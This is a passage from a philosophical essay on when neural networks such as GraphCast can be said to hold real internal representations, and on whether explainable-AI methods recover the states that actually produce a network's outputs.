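Krakauer and Ramsey would regard causal use as too weak a condition, since a gun's firing pin meets it. This is an objection to treating causal use as sufficient for representation, but not to realism about parts, because the firing pin is certainly a working part of the gun. Aizawa might call the condition too strong. Aizawa defends inferring representations from behaviour, as scientists infer many other things they can't observe, and such an inference doesn't require an experiment on the state itself. This is a good reason not to demand interventions on human brains,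 where they are difficult. Engineers have less reason to skip the experiment, because they can change any activation in an AI system.

Freeborn's stable bridge principles resemble the requirement of a fixed mapping. Sullivan would probably resist the demand for simplicity, since Sullivan holds that a network may represent its target through a key that nobody has found yet. Anyone who expects networks to store information in forms alien to us has the same worry. But without limits on the mapping, almost any network can be read as implementing any algorithm, so a realist who drops the simplicity condition needs another limit. Until researchers find the key, the reasonable attitude is to suspend judgement.

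Geiger and colleagues also think that computation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction, which supports testing in new conditions. Pizzochero and Ratti accept such tests, but they don't think that passing them would be a miracle that needs a realist explanation. A follower of van Fraassen would instead object that all the new storms are observable, so however many of them the match survives, the results give no reason to believe in a match with anything unobservable.

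If a state meets all three conditions, realism about parts is warranted, and so is realism about structure within the range of the tests. The state might still have no content. For example, on theories that tie content to history, the states of the chance copy of AlphaFold 2 would have none.

By these standards, the cyclone feature is a real part of GraphCast. The case for structure is weaker, because the feature matches storms only roughly and AI weather models tend to fail on extremes. The orbit network's supposed gravitational force fails at an earlier step, because the researchers found no stable mapping from the network's states to the force.

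### What explainable AI should recover

Explainable AI tries to make opaque systems intelligible to people. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argued in 2024 that if these systems succeed because they contain accurate representations, a method for explaining them in science should uncover the representations they actually use. They added that not every method can do this. In 2026, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel reached a weaker conclusion, which leads to a weaker requirement. If success depends on hidden quasi-representations, the method should recover states that fit the target and play a role in producing the output, whether or not those states are about anything.

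Many methods fit a simpler model to a network's outputs and don't look for such states inside it. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explainable AI has had to prioritize ease of understanding over completeness and even realism, so its explanations often aren't faithful to how a network computes its answers.

Suppose a network forecasts wind on a coast from the difference in air pressure between land and sea. An analyst fits a short list of if–then rules to a year of its forecasts. Temperature and pressure usually vary together there, so rules about temperature reproduce the forecasts on 95% of days. The rules are easy to read and mostly predict the network's output correctly, but they misidentify what produces it. On a day when the temperatures are equal but the pressures differ, the rules predict calm weather while the network forecasts a gale. The analyst could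 have found the mistake by changing the internal state that matches the pressure difference.

The rules might still be good enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of what the network will do on a normal day, but they are not enough for a scientist who hopes to learn from the network what causes the wind, or for an engineer who has to know when the network will fail. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal parts and processes that produce a network's behaviour.

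Such methods come closer to what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's argument requires, but they also simplify the network. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a network's activations only approximately, and what it leaves out may affect the output. The argument from success doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a reason to think that suitable states exist but doesn't guarantee that people can find or understand them.

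An explanation that cites internal states can be very useful even if those states are about nothing. Suppose a network trained at one hospital labels a healthy sample from another hospital as cancerous. Engineers find that a state that correlated with cancer at the first hospital responds to the second hospital's stain, and that this state raised the sample's cancer score. They now know what went wrong and what to change.

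If the network's internal state has no content, it can't misrepresent anything, so we can say only loosely that the network mistook the stain for cancer. The output is an error only by the pathologists' standard. Engineers' labels for such states also partly reflect their own interests, so a list of what a network "knows about" includes only the matches that somebody found worth naming.

The explanation would also lack reasons in the ordinary sense. When a pathologist justifies a diagnosis by the shape of the cells, colleagues can ask whether the pathologist saw the cells correctly and drew a sensible conclusion. A network's state can cause its diagnosis, and the match between that state and diseased tissue can give a doctor a reason to trust the diagnosis. But if the state is about nothing, the network had no reason of its own for making it.
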